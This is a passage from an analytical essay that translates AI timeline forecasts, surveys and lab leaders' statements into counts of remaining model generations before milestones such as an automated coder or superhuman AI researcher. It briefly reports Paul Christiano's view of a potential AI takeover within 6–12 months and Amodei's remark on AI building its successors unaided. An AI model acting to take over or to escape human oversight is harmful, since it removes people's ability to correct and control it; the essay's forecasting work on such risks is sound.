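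Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the same problem with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" is a network divided into parts, only some of which process any given piece of text. It might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but three-quarters in a run of 10²⁵. The value of e then depends on the size of the runs, and therefore on c. The formula treats e and c as separate, which is safe for a year or so but less safe if compute growth changes a lot.

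The next table applies the formula with different published estimates. *Orders of magnitude* is abbreviated to OOM.

| Source of the estimates | c | e | OOM a year | OOM to the end of 2027 | Tenfold generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI; Ho and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 1.48 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Todd | 4 | 3 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Epoch AI; Patel and Han | 5 | 1.9 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1 |
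| No growth in compute; Ho and colleagues | 1 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0 |

The hundredfold count is zero in every row, so the choice of estimate hardly affects the result for a date this close, although three of the five rows are only just above the threshold. The last row is the case Kaplan thinks possible, in which a developer stays at the frontier without increasing compute per model. It is probably too low for the reason given above: if compute has contributed so little, efficiency must have improved by more than sixfold a year.

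### From effective compute to a capability score

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model connects this method to the ECI. As of August 2026, it treats a model's score as a straight-line function of the logarithm of its effective compute:

**ECI = 161 + k × log₁₀(E / E₀)**

Here E₀ is the leading model's effective compute in August 2026, when its score was 161, and *k* is the number of points that each order of magnitude adds to the score. The forecasters choose *k* so that the current growth in effective compute produces the current rise in scores, which they estimate at 15 points a year. If effective compute grows by 1.48 orders of magnitude a year, *k* is 15 / 1.48, or about 10. A tenfold generation is then nearly the same as a 10-point generation.

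If we trust the ECI, we can skip c and e and multiply the yearly rise by the number of years. A rise of 15 points a year adds 16 points by the end of 2027, enough for one 10-point generation or three 5-point ones. Epoch AI's own trend is slightly slower, at 14 points a year, and gives one 10-point generation or two 5-point ones.

The value of *k* is fitted to the present rate of progress and may not last. Epoch AI finds that the scores of models without reasoning training rose by only 6 points a year. If effective compute was already growing at its present rate, each order of magnitude added about 4 points, less than half of today's figure. Another change of method as large as the arrival of reasoning models could shift *k* again. The AI Futures Project also has doubts about treating training compute as a single number that determines capability, and now shows the ECI by default instead of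 effective compute.

### Limits on compute growth

Constant growth is a reasonable assumption over one year but not over ten. Epoch AI reports that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, while each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance. The product of these two rates accounts for the fivefold growth in compute. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025. At 3.5-fold a year, the equivalent run would cost about $260 billion in 2030 and about $140 trillion in 2035, which is more than the world now produces in a year.

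The supply of chips will probably limit growth before that. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A leading company can grow faster than this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI points out that most of it still belongs to others, but that a few companies may capture much more of it within a few years. Suppose a company has 10% of the total and grows fivefold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Its share doubles every year and reaches 80% after three years, after which the company can hardly grow faster than supply. Speeding up supply would also be difficult, because the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

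Developers have also been adding compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense because a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. It expects runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. The later end of the interval seems more likely if gw is right that the largest runs now take only three or four months. If run length stopped growing and no other source of compute growth replaced it, c would fall from 5 to about 3.6. Until then, longer runs push the two counts in opposite directions, because they raise compute but also lengthen the calendar spacing.

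Compute growth doesn't have to slow soon. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so companies have already planned much of the capacity for 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times that of today's largest site. It also thinks the main trends can continue through 2030. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt expected compute growth to start slowing slightly earlier, around 2029.

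The table shows how a slowdown after 2030 would change the tenfold count. In the fourth column, spending on training stops growing, so compute rises only as chips get cheaper, by 1.5-fold a year. In the fifth, efficiency growth also falls, from sixfold to twofold.

| Milestone at the end of | Calendar count, 12 months | Tenfold count, constant growth | Compute slows after 2030 | Compute and efficiency slow after 2030 |
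|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2035 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| 2040 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The last column may well be more realistic than the one before it. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute. Some methods only help in larger runs, as in Davidson's example, so they would add little once runs stopped growing. Data could also be a limit. Patel and Han note that nobody is generating a second internet and that filtering the existing one can only help so much. They see no particular reason why synthetic data, which AI models write for training other models, wouldn't fill the gap, but they didn't test this.

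The calendar count adds one generation a year even when compute growth slows and each generation is a smaller step. In the last column, effective compute grows threefold a year after 2030, compared with thirtyfold now, so a yearly model in 2035 would be about a third as large a step as it is today, measured in orders of magnitude.

For distant dates, the growth rates must also match those assumed in the forecast. Suppose a milestone requires 1,000 times more effective compute. It is three tenfold generations away however fast compute grows, but it will arrive in about two years if compute grows thirtyfold a year and in more than six if it grows threefold. A forecaster who expects growth to slow from the first rate to the second will already have chosen the later date. Combining that date with today's faster rate would give about nine generations instead of three.

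A slowdown does increase the number of models within each step. If compute grows thirtyfold a year, a tenfold step takes eight months, and a developer that finishes a model every six months will usually finish only one in that time. If compute grows threefold a year, the same step takes 25 months, long enough for four models.

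## What counts do forecasters' dates imply?

The conversion so far has used a single, known date for the milestone. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years, which makes the count uncertain too.

The count N = floor((D + *a*) / S) is no greater than *k* if (D + *a*) / S is less than *k* + 1. Rearranging this gives

**P(N ≤ k) = P(D < (k + 1)S − a)**

The chance of at most *k* more generations is the chance that the milestone arrives before generation *k* + 1 is due. For example, with six months between generations and *a* set to zero, N is 2 or less if the milestone arrives within 18 months. The table gives the deadlines for small counts.

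| Count | Deadline, 3-month spacing | Deadline, 6-month spacing | Deadline, 12-month spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 0 | 6 March 2027 | 6 June 2027 | 6 December 2027 |
| N ≤ 1 | 6 June 2027 | 6 December 2027 | 6 December 2028 |
| N ≤ 2 | 6 September 2027 | 6 June 2028 | 6 December 2029 |
| N ≤ 3 | 6 December 2027 | 6 December 2028 | 6 December 2030 |

If the developer's last generation is already a month old, every deadline moves a month earlier.

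### Why the median and the average can mislead

A later milestone date never lowers the count, so the median date always gives the median count. But the median doesn't determine the rest of the distribution, so two forecasters with the same median can disagree widely about the chance of a very small count.

The average is worse because forecasts of AI usually have a long right tail. Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone is equally likely to be 9, 15, 21, 60 or 240 months away. At a six-month spacing, the counts are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 40. The median is 3 but the average is 11.2, which is higher than four of the five possible counts. If the forecaster changes only the last date, from 240 months away to 480, the average rises to 19.2.

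For planning, the chance of very few generations matters most, because an alignment plan that works with two generations to learn from gains little from having 39. A plan that needs *r* generations before the one that reaches the milestone fails whenever N is *r* or less. In the example, a plan that needs two has a 40% chance of failing, and moving the last date further away would not change that.

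### The AI Futures Project's dates in 2026

At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median forecast of late 2029 for the Automated Coder (AC). His colleague Eli Lifland's median was early 2032. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Counted from 6 December 2026 with six months between generations, the number of remaining model generations falls from 5 to 3 on Kokotajlo's dates and from 10 to 7 on Lifland's.

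Much of the change came from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon he expected AC to need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower horizon alone brings AC forward by about six months, or one generation.

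In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their dates only slightly but changed their preferred method. They now extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If the uplift is u₀ today, AC requires an uplift of u, and the part above 1 doubles every *d* months, the time to AC is

**t = d × log₂((u − 1) / (u₀ − 1))**

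Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates imply 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028 and gives a count of 2 at a six-month spacing. But he thought the present uplift could be as low as about 1.04, in which case AC would take 8.9 doublings and arrive in spring 2030, for a count of 6. Most of a count can therefore depend on how much AI helps programmers now.

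Halstead's August forecast has a long tail. He gave AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If a new generation comes out every six months, this means a 60% chance of at most six generations before AC and a 20% chance of more than 16.

The dates then moved sharply earlier. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) an even chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, largely because METR had found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

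A milestone on the last day of 2027 gives a count of 2 at a six-month spacing, so there is at least a 35–65% chance that N is 2 or less for TED-AI. The chance could be higher because the count stays at 2 until 6 June 2028, and the forecast doesn't cover those five months. With the same probability, N is at most 4 at a three-month spacing and at most 1 at a twelve-month spacing.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when SAR will arrive. In the table and the rest of this section, a month means its 15th day and a year means its last day. "Early", "mid" and "late" mean 15 February, 1 July and 15 November.

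| Method | SAR arrives | N, 3 months | N, 6 months | N, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 | 2–3 | 1 | 0 |
| Each ECI point adds more research speed than the last | July or December 2027 | 2–4 | 1–2 | 0–1 |
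| Anthropic's share of automated research tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Staff's own estimates of AI's help keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

They also cite a toy model by Tom Davidson that suggests SAR in 2027 if AI can keep improving itself through better software alone.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods rely on figures from inside one company, Anthropic. The earliest date also deserves the most doubt. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, an acceleration as large as the one METR's report implied had less than a 4% chance, so the runs that match it come from the extreme tail of its distribution. The surprise may mean that the model is wrong, and the authors could not settle on an explanation. A date of February 2027 would also leave Anthropic no time to pretrain a new base model in a run that starts in January,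 so it would have to reach SAR with a model it already has, perhaps after more post-training.

On the other hand, most of the simpler methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make the dates earlier.

All the November forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows development by much. The group used to be vague about this condition but made it explicit in August. To get an unconditional count, one has to account for the chance of a slowdown. For example, if there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that rules out TED-AI before 2028, the group's 35–65% becomes about 26–49%.

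In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. But he would be surprised if developers had nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028 (a count of 4 at six-month spacing) without having done anything to slow down. He argues that a plan is no good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. On that view, planners should prepare for a count of 1 or 2 without relying on it.

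According to the same post, Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6–12 months. At a six-month spacing, that would leave at most one more generation, so his hope that current methods will help for "the next few model generations" is less reassuring. But a takeover is a different milestone from SAR, and Christiano describes it as a risk rather than a central forecast.

### Surveys, panels and prediction markets

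Large groups of forecasters give much later dates, but they are answering different questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. With a new model generation every six months, those dates are 42 and 180 generations away.

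This difference of 138 generations comes from one group of researchers in one survey. It is hard to justify, since occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better than people can presumably do every job. AI Impacts asked when machines *could* do the work, not when employers would use them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless explains the gap by treating full automation as a matter of economic deployment as well as capability. Some researchers may have answered about deployment anyway, or thought of more obstacles when they pictured whole jobs.

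The wording affects small counts too. The researchers gave the task milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, but the occupation milestone didn't reach a 10% chance until 2037. The 2027 date means that a survey with a median of 42 generations also implies at least a 10% chance of two or fewer.

For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points on the distribution instead of the median. Its combined forecast for tasks and occupations gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. At one generation every six months, those dates give 44 and 154 generations, a range that conveys the uncertainty much better than a single count.

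Survey dates can also move quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the median for occupations 48 years earlier. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the new expectations as "sooner than we thought" but gives no median years, so the counts here use the 2023 figures.

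Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, from April and May 2026, by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). For these forecasts, AGI must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job.

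The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The experts' median of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying their probabilities by 80% to account for it gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is then around 2057, which raises the count at a six-month spacing from 48 to 62 generations. The average count is even less useful than the median, because the 20% chance of at least 146 more generations adds at least 29 to it.

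LEAP's experts also forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would be at least comparable to agriculture's, a standard fairly close to transformative AI. That is well above the roughly 20% chance they gave to AGI by 2039, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the first is an average and the second comes from medians. Even so, many experts seem to think AI could transform society before it meets LEAP's demanding definition of AGI.

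Prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the views of anyone who takes part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* put prediction markets' central estimates, as of early 2026, in the 2030s. That means 6 to 26 generations at a six-month spacing, depending on the year. These estimates predate METR's November report, so they may have changed since.

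Mowshowitz lists several other things that people mean by "timelines", including the time until humans can no longer change the outcome. That point matters most to researchers who hope to correct their mistakes. It could come well before or after AGI, and none of these surveys gives a date for it.

### Reasons for expecting a later date

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated about a 15% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029, and a 45% chance by the start of 2033. If generations are six months apart, the 2033 forecast implied a 45% chance of at most 12 generations. He had lengthened his timelines after GPT-5, and expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days. He calculated that the time horizon would need to double every 96 days for AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and he gave AI about a 25% chance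 of reaching that level by then.

METR's November figure of 110 days is much closer to the fast case than to the one he expected. At that rate, AI would reach month-long tasks around May 2028. His forecast then allowed about two years to automate research engineering and another three to eighteen months to automate the rest of AI research, which gives a date between August 2030 and November 2031, or 7 to 9 generations. Much of the disagreement with Lifland and colleagues is therefore about what remains to be done once AI can handle month-long tasks. Their evidence from Anthropic suggests that this remaining work will take less time than he thought in 2025.

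A more sceptical forecast, from October 2025, gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance within seven years. At a six-month spacing, that makes at least 11 more generations nearly certain. The argument was that benchmarks favour tasks that software can easily grade, while most real work is hard to grade. Language models also need far more examples than people do, and there is no equivalent of the internet's text for teaching them to do long practical tasks. AGI would therefore need a new approach, which could hardly go from an idea to a working system in seven years.

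One reply is that large language models went from an obscure idea in 2018 to a huge industry seven years later. The sceptic can answer that even those seven years did not produce AGI. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which weakens the sceptic's argument from AI's lack of novel scientific discoveries. It weakens the point about grading less, because proofs are unusually easy to check.

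The sceptic also defined AGI as a system that needs no more examples than a person to learn something new. A company could reach SAR with a system that learns very inefficiently, as long as it could afford the training. So even if the forecast is right about that kind of AGI, it could be a bad guide to the number of models before SAR.

### The counts compared

The fourth column gives counts at spacings of 3, 6 and 12 months. The last column gives the chance of two generations or fewer at a six-month spacing, which is the chance that the milestone arrives before 6 June 2028.

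| Forecast | Milestone | Date | N | Chance that N ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, late 2025 (Kokotajlo) | AC | Late 2029 | 11 / 5 / 2 | Under 50% |
| AI Futures Project, spring 2026 (Kokotajlo) | AC | Mid-2028 | 6 / 3 / 1 | Just under 50% |
| AI Futures Project, spring 2026 (Lifland) | AC | Mid-2030 | 14 / 7 / 3 | Under 50% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | 8 / 4 / 2 | Under 50% |
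| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | At most 4 / 2 / 1 | Over 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | At most 4 / 2 / 1 | At least 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Probably by the end of 2028 | At most 8 / 4 / 2 | Roughly half |
| Prediction markets, early 2026 | AGI, various definitions | 2030s | 12–52 / 6–26 / 3–13 | – |
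| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | All AI research automated | 45% before 2033 | At most 24 / 12 / 6 | Under 15% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | 2047 | 84 / 42 / 21 | At least 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | 360 / 180 / 90 | Under 10% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, LEAP definition | 2050, if before 2100 | 96 / 48 / 24 | Under 20% |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, LEAP definition | 2047, if before 2100 | 84 / 42 / 21 | – |
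| Sceptical forecast, October 2025 | Human-like AGI | Under 0.1% before October 2032 | At least 23 / 11 / 5 | Under 0.1% |

The counts for distant dates mean very little. They assume the spacing between generations will stay the same for decades, although developers have been making frontier chatbots for only about four years. Small changes in spacing add up over many generations. If the next generation takes six months and each one after that takes 10% longer than the last, there would be 18 generations by the end of 2050, compared with 48 at constant spacing. If each took 2% less time than the last, there would be 162. All three assumptions give two generations by the end of 2027.

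Counting in effective compute doesn't avoid the problem, because compute can't keep growing at its present rate for decades either. A milestone in 2050 might also depend on a system not descended from today's models, and then it would be unclear what to count. The useful part of these forecasts is the probability that a milestone arrives in the next few years.

### How well have forecasters done?

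Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, but Todd found that their "six months" worked well when read as six to eighteen months.

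| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
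| Most forecasters, including Todd: no large effect on GDP or employment yet | Correct |

Todd blames two mistakes for his own slow forecasts. He expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 rate, but it didn't. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise in the middle of a benchmark's range, where going from 10% to 20% can take about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%.

The worst miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. At one generation every six months, the survey's median implied about 59 generations, but only three fit between the survey and that September. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

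Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. It was fairly close on two other tests and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

These results justify giving more weight to small counts, but not applying one correction to every date. The mathematics forecast seems to have been wrong by a factor of about 17, while the revenue forecast was off by less than a year. There is also a selection effect, because we can already learn that a prediction for 2050 was too late, if the event happens now, but we can't yet learn that it was too early. Forecasters did much better on the economy, which changes more slowly than test scores and is closer to some definitions of AGI.

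As a rough test, one could halve the remaining time in the LEAP and AI Impacts forecasts. The LEAP experts' 20% chance by 2039 would become a 20% chance by mid-2033, and at one generation every six months, the count would fall from 26 to 13. Halving makes less sense for the AI Futures Project's November dates, because the project has already moved them earlier in response to this year's progress, and halving the remaining time would count that evidence twice.

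For company leaders, the correction moves the forecast later. If a leader says a milestone is six months away, Todd's range is six to eighteen months, or 1 to 3 model generations at a six-month spacing.

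## What counts do lab leaders' statements imply?

Unlike forecasters, the heads of AI companies rarely publish a probability for each year. Instead, they name a date, set a goal for their company, or describe what the next models will be able to do. The formula can use a date directly. A goal also provides a date, but not the probability that the company will meet it. A remark about "the next generation" already contains a count, though its starting point is often unclear.

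### Dates

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. Counted from that month, the range runs from October 2028 to October 2029, which is 22.3 to 34.3 months after 6 December 2026. That gives 3 to 5 generations at a six-month spacing and 1 or 2 at a twelve-month spacing. Counting the two to three years from 6 December would wrongly give 4 to 6 generations at the six-month spacing.

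Hassabis has changed his estimate quickly. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take a year at most. Counted from the same day as his latest estimate, the June range gives 5 to 9 generations at six-month spacing. The top of his range therefore fell by four generations in four months, entirely because he revised his forecast.

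Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gives an earlier date for an easier milestone. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). That implies a 65% chance that Minimal AGI arrives within 4, 2 or 1 more generations, if generations are 3, 6 or 12 months apart respectively.

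By minimal AGI, Legg means an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Hassabis wants a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. Very few people could do that, so Legg and Hassabis may not disagree. If both are right and generations are six months apart, Hassabis's AGI would come one to three generations after Legg's.

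The Einstein Test would be awkward to use as the end point of a count. Every frontier model's training data includes text about relativity, so a company would have to train a special model for the test. That model would have far less text to train on and might fail for that reason alone.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. There is time for 8, 4 or 2 generations before then. But total capacity depends on how many copies of a model are running as well as how capable each one is, so companies could in principle reach this milestone by building enough data centres for the models they already have.

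Some of the dates lab leaders give are the latest they expect. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman in September 2025 as saying he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, there were no models that could do things people cannot. The end of 2030 allows up to 16, 8 or 4 generations, but Altman was giving a date by which he felt nearly sure, so his central estimate must have been earlier. AI's recent proofs of long-open mathematical problems arguably meet his description already.

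### Company goals

OpenAI set two research goals in late October 2025. Pachocki said the company planned to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026, The Decoder reported. The second goal was a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, which is now 15.3 months away. That leaves 5, 2 or 1 generations, depending on the spacing between them. At a three-month spacing, the fifth generation would arrive on 6 March 2028, so the count would fall to 4 if OpenAI reached the second goal in February.

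OpenAI says it met the first goal on time. According to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), Pachocki said in August that Astra, then unreleased, was the intern he had aimed for. Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026) reports that Altman announced the achievement at a company event on 29 September.

The first goal also shows how many models one such step can take. After setting it, OpenAI released seven frontier models under new names, from GPT-5.1 through GPT-6 Astra. They included only one new whole version number and between one and five new base models. At the 2026 median of 2.1 months between frontier releases, OpenAI would release seven more before March 2028.

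A goal is weaker evidence than a forecast in one respect, because the company decides whether it has met the goal. "Autonomous AI researcher" is also less precise than Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). OpenAI could meet its goal before reaching SAR, with a system that runs whole projects unaided but has worse ideas than the best human researchers.

OpenAI's target date may also be outdated. In September 2026 the company was still using March 2028, which it had chosen almost a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues have since moved their forecasts earlier and expect SAR in 2027. Outsiders don't usually expect a harder milestone sooner than a company's own target for an easier one, so either they are too optimistic or OpenAI has allowed itself extra time.

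### "The next generation"

Altman spoke at an Amazon Web Services conference on 1 December 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. A fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：下一代AI模型或将是人类接触过的“最聪明的事物”* (2026), adds that he expected AI to be able to do completely different things by the end of 2027. It also translates "class" as "generation", so a count of generations based on this account may depend on the translator's choice of word.

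Taken at face value, the remark gives a count of 1 without any need for a date. But there are several models Altman could have meant:

| Meaning of "next" | N |
|---|---|
| A model OpenAI has finished but not released | 0 |
| The model now in training, or the next to start | 1 |
| The model after that | 2 |
| GPT-7, if it comes 12.9 months after GPT-6 | 1 by whole version number; 3 at three-month spacing |

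A count of 0 is quite plausible, because OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss already includes an internal model that is better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Lab leaders also often talk about models that only they and their staff have seen. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙) reports that in July 2026 Altman admitted he might be too confident about the models OpenAI was about to release. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. For researchers outside the company, the count would still be 1.

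"Generation" can also describe the size of an improvement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Such a leap has no defined minimum size, and it could be one new model or the combined progress of several.

Altman and Brockman have since called for AI companies to agree on limits to the intelligence of their systems, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). As with Pachocki's proposed limits, each step would mark a generation, so companies would need to define a generation more firmly by deciding how big a step is.

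Other remarks describe a future ability and give only a vague date. Amodei thinks it possible that AI will build its own successors unaided in the near future. If "near" means within a year, at most 4, 2 or 1 generations remain. If it means within two years, at most 8, 4 or 2 remain. Neither reading gives a probability, and Amodei hopes the law will prevent this from happening.

Pachocki has warned that AI-assisted research could speed up pretraining as soon as 2027. This could mean less time between base models or a larger improvement from each one to the next, so the warning can't be converted into a count of generations by itself.

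### Statements that give no useful count

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026). If AGI has arrived, the remaining count is zero. A few days earlier, Altman estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI internally by December 2026, which also implies a count of zero. In July he had gone further, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). That remark includes no date or milestone that anyone could check.

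Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, is at the other extreme. Aivora AI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* reports his view that AGI is nowhere close, alongside Altman's retreat from saying that OpenAI had basically built it. Nadella's view rules out a very small count for whatever he means by AGI, but he gives no date from which to calculate a larger one. A table of dated statements therefore leans towards early arrival, because it leaves out people like Nadella.

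### The counts compared

| Speaker | Milestone | Wording | Date | N at 3 / 6 / 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | 7–11 / 3–5 / 1–2 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | End of 2027 | At most 4 / 2 / 1 (65% chance) |
| OpenAI | Autonomous AI researcher | Company goal | March 2028 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
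| Altman | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | Could happen by the end of 2028 | End of 2028 | At most 8 / 4 / 2 |
| Altman, September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | "Very surprised" if not by 2030 | End of 2030 | At most 16 / 8 / 4 |
| Altman, August 2026 | AGI by OpenAI's own standard | Declared internally | December 2026 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Altman, December 2026 | Smartest thing known | Next class of models | None | 0, 1 or more |
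| Amodei, November 2026 | AI builds its successors unaided | Near future | None | At most 4 / 2 / 1 if within a year |
| Pachocki | Faster pretraining | As soon as 2027 | 2027 | Changes the spacing |
| Nadella | AGI | Nowhere close | None | – |

### Incentives and inside knowledge

Leaders often make these statements while selling something. Altman made his remark about the next class of models on stage with the head of AWS, at the conference where the two companies announced a much bigger partnership. The deal included offering OpenAI's new cybersecurity model to AWS customers, with up to $25 million in computing credits. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, and investors in such a company would like to hear that AI will soon transform science.

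But an early date can also be inconvenient, because it gives governments a reason to regulate quickly. Hassabis shortened his timeline even though he argued in the same interview that wrong regulation is worse than none. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Pachocki has written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" (quoted in Willison, 2026), although he also sees a strong case for training smarter models quickly to defend against other AI. These remarks show that the leaders know about the pressure, but they don't show how well the leaders resist it.

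The best reason to listen to lab leaders is that they see results early. Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023, an internal project called RLSlow first made him confident that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first such model to the public, a preview of o1, in September 2024. Its leaders thus had more than a year's notice of the largest recent change in post-training, or about two generations at a six-month spacing. Such notice helps a lot in forecasting one or two generations ahead, but lab leaders predicting events three years away have to extrapolate much as outsiders do.

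Their record is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by early September and marked only one as correct. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies:

- Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk, who founded xAI, expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

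Five predictions are far too few for a success rate, especially as the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It also marks a prediction as wrong if the event comes a few months late. But two of these three misses were about how people would use AI at work, while the prediction that came true was about AI's ability to earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

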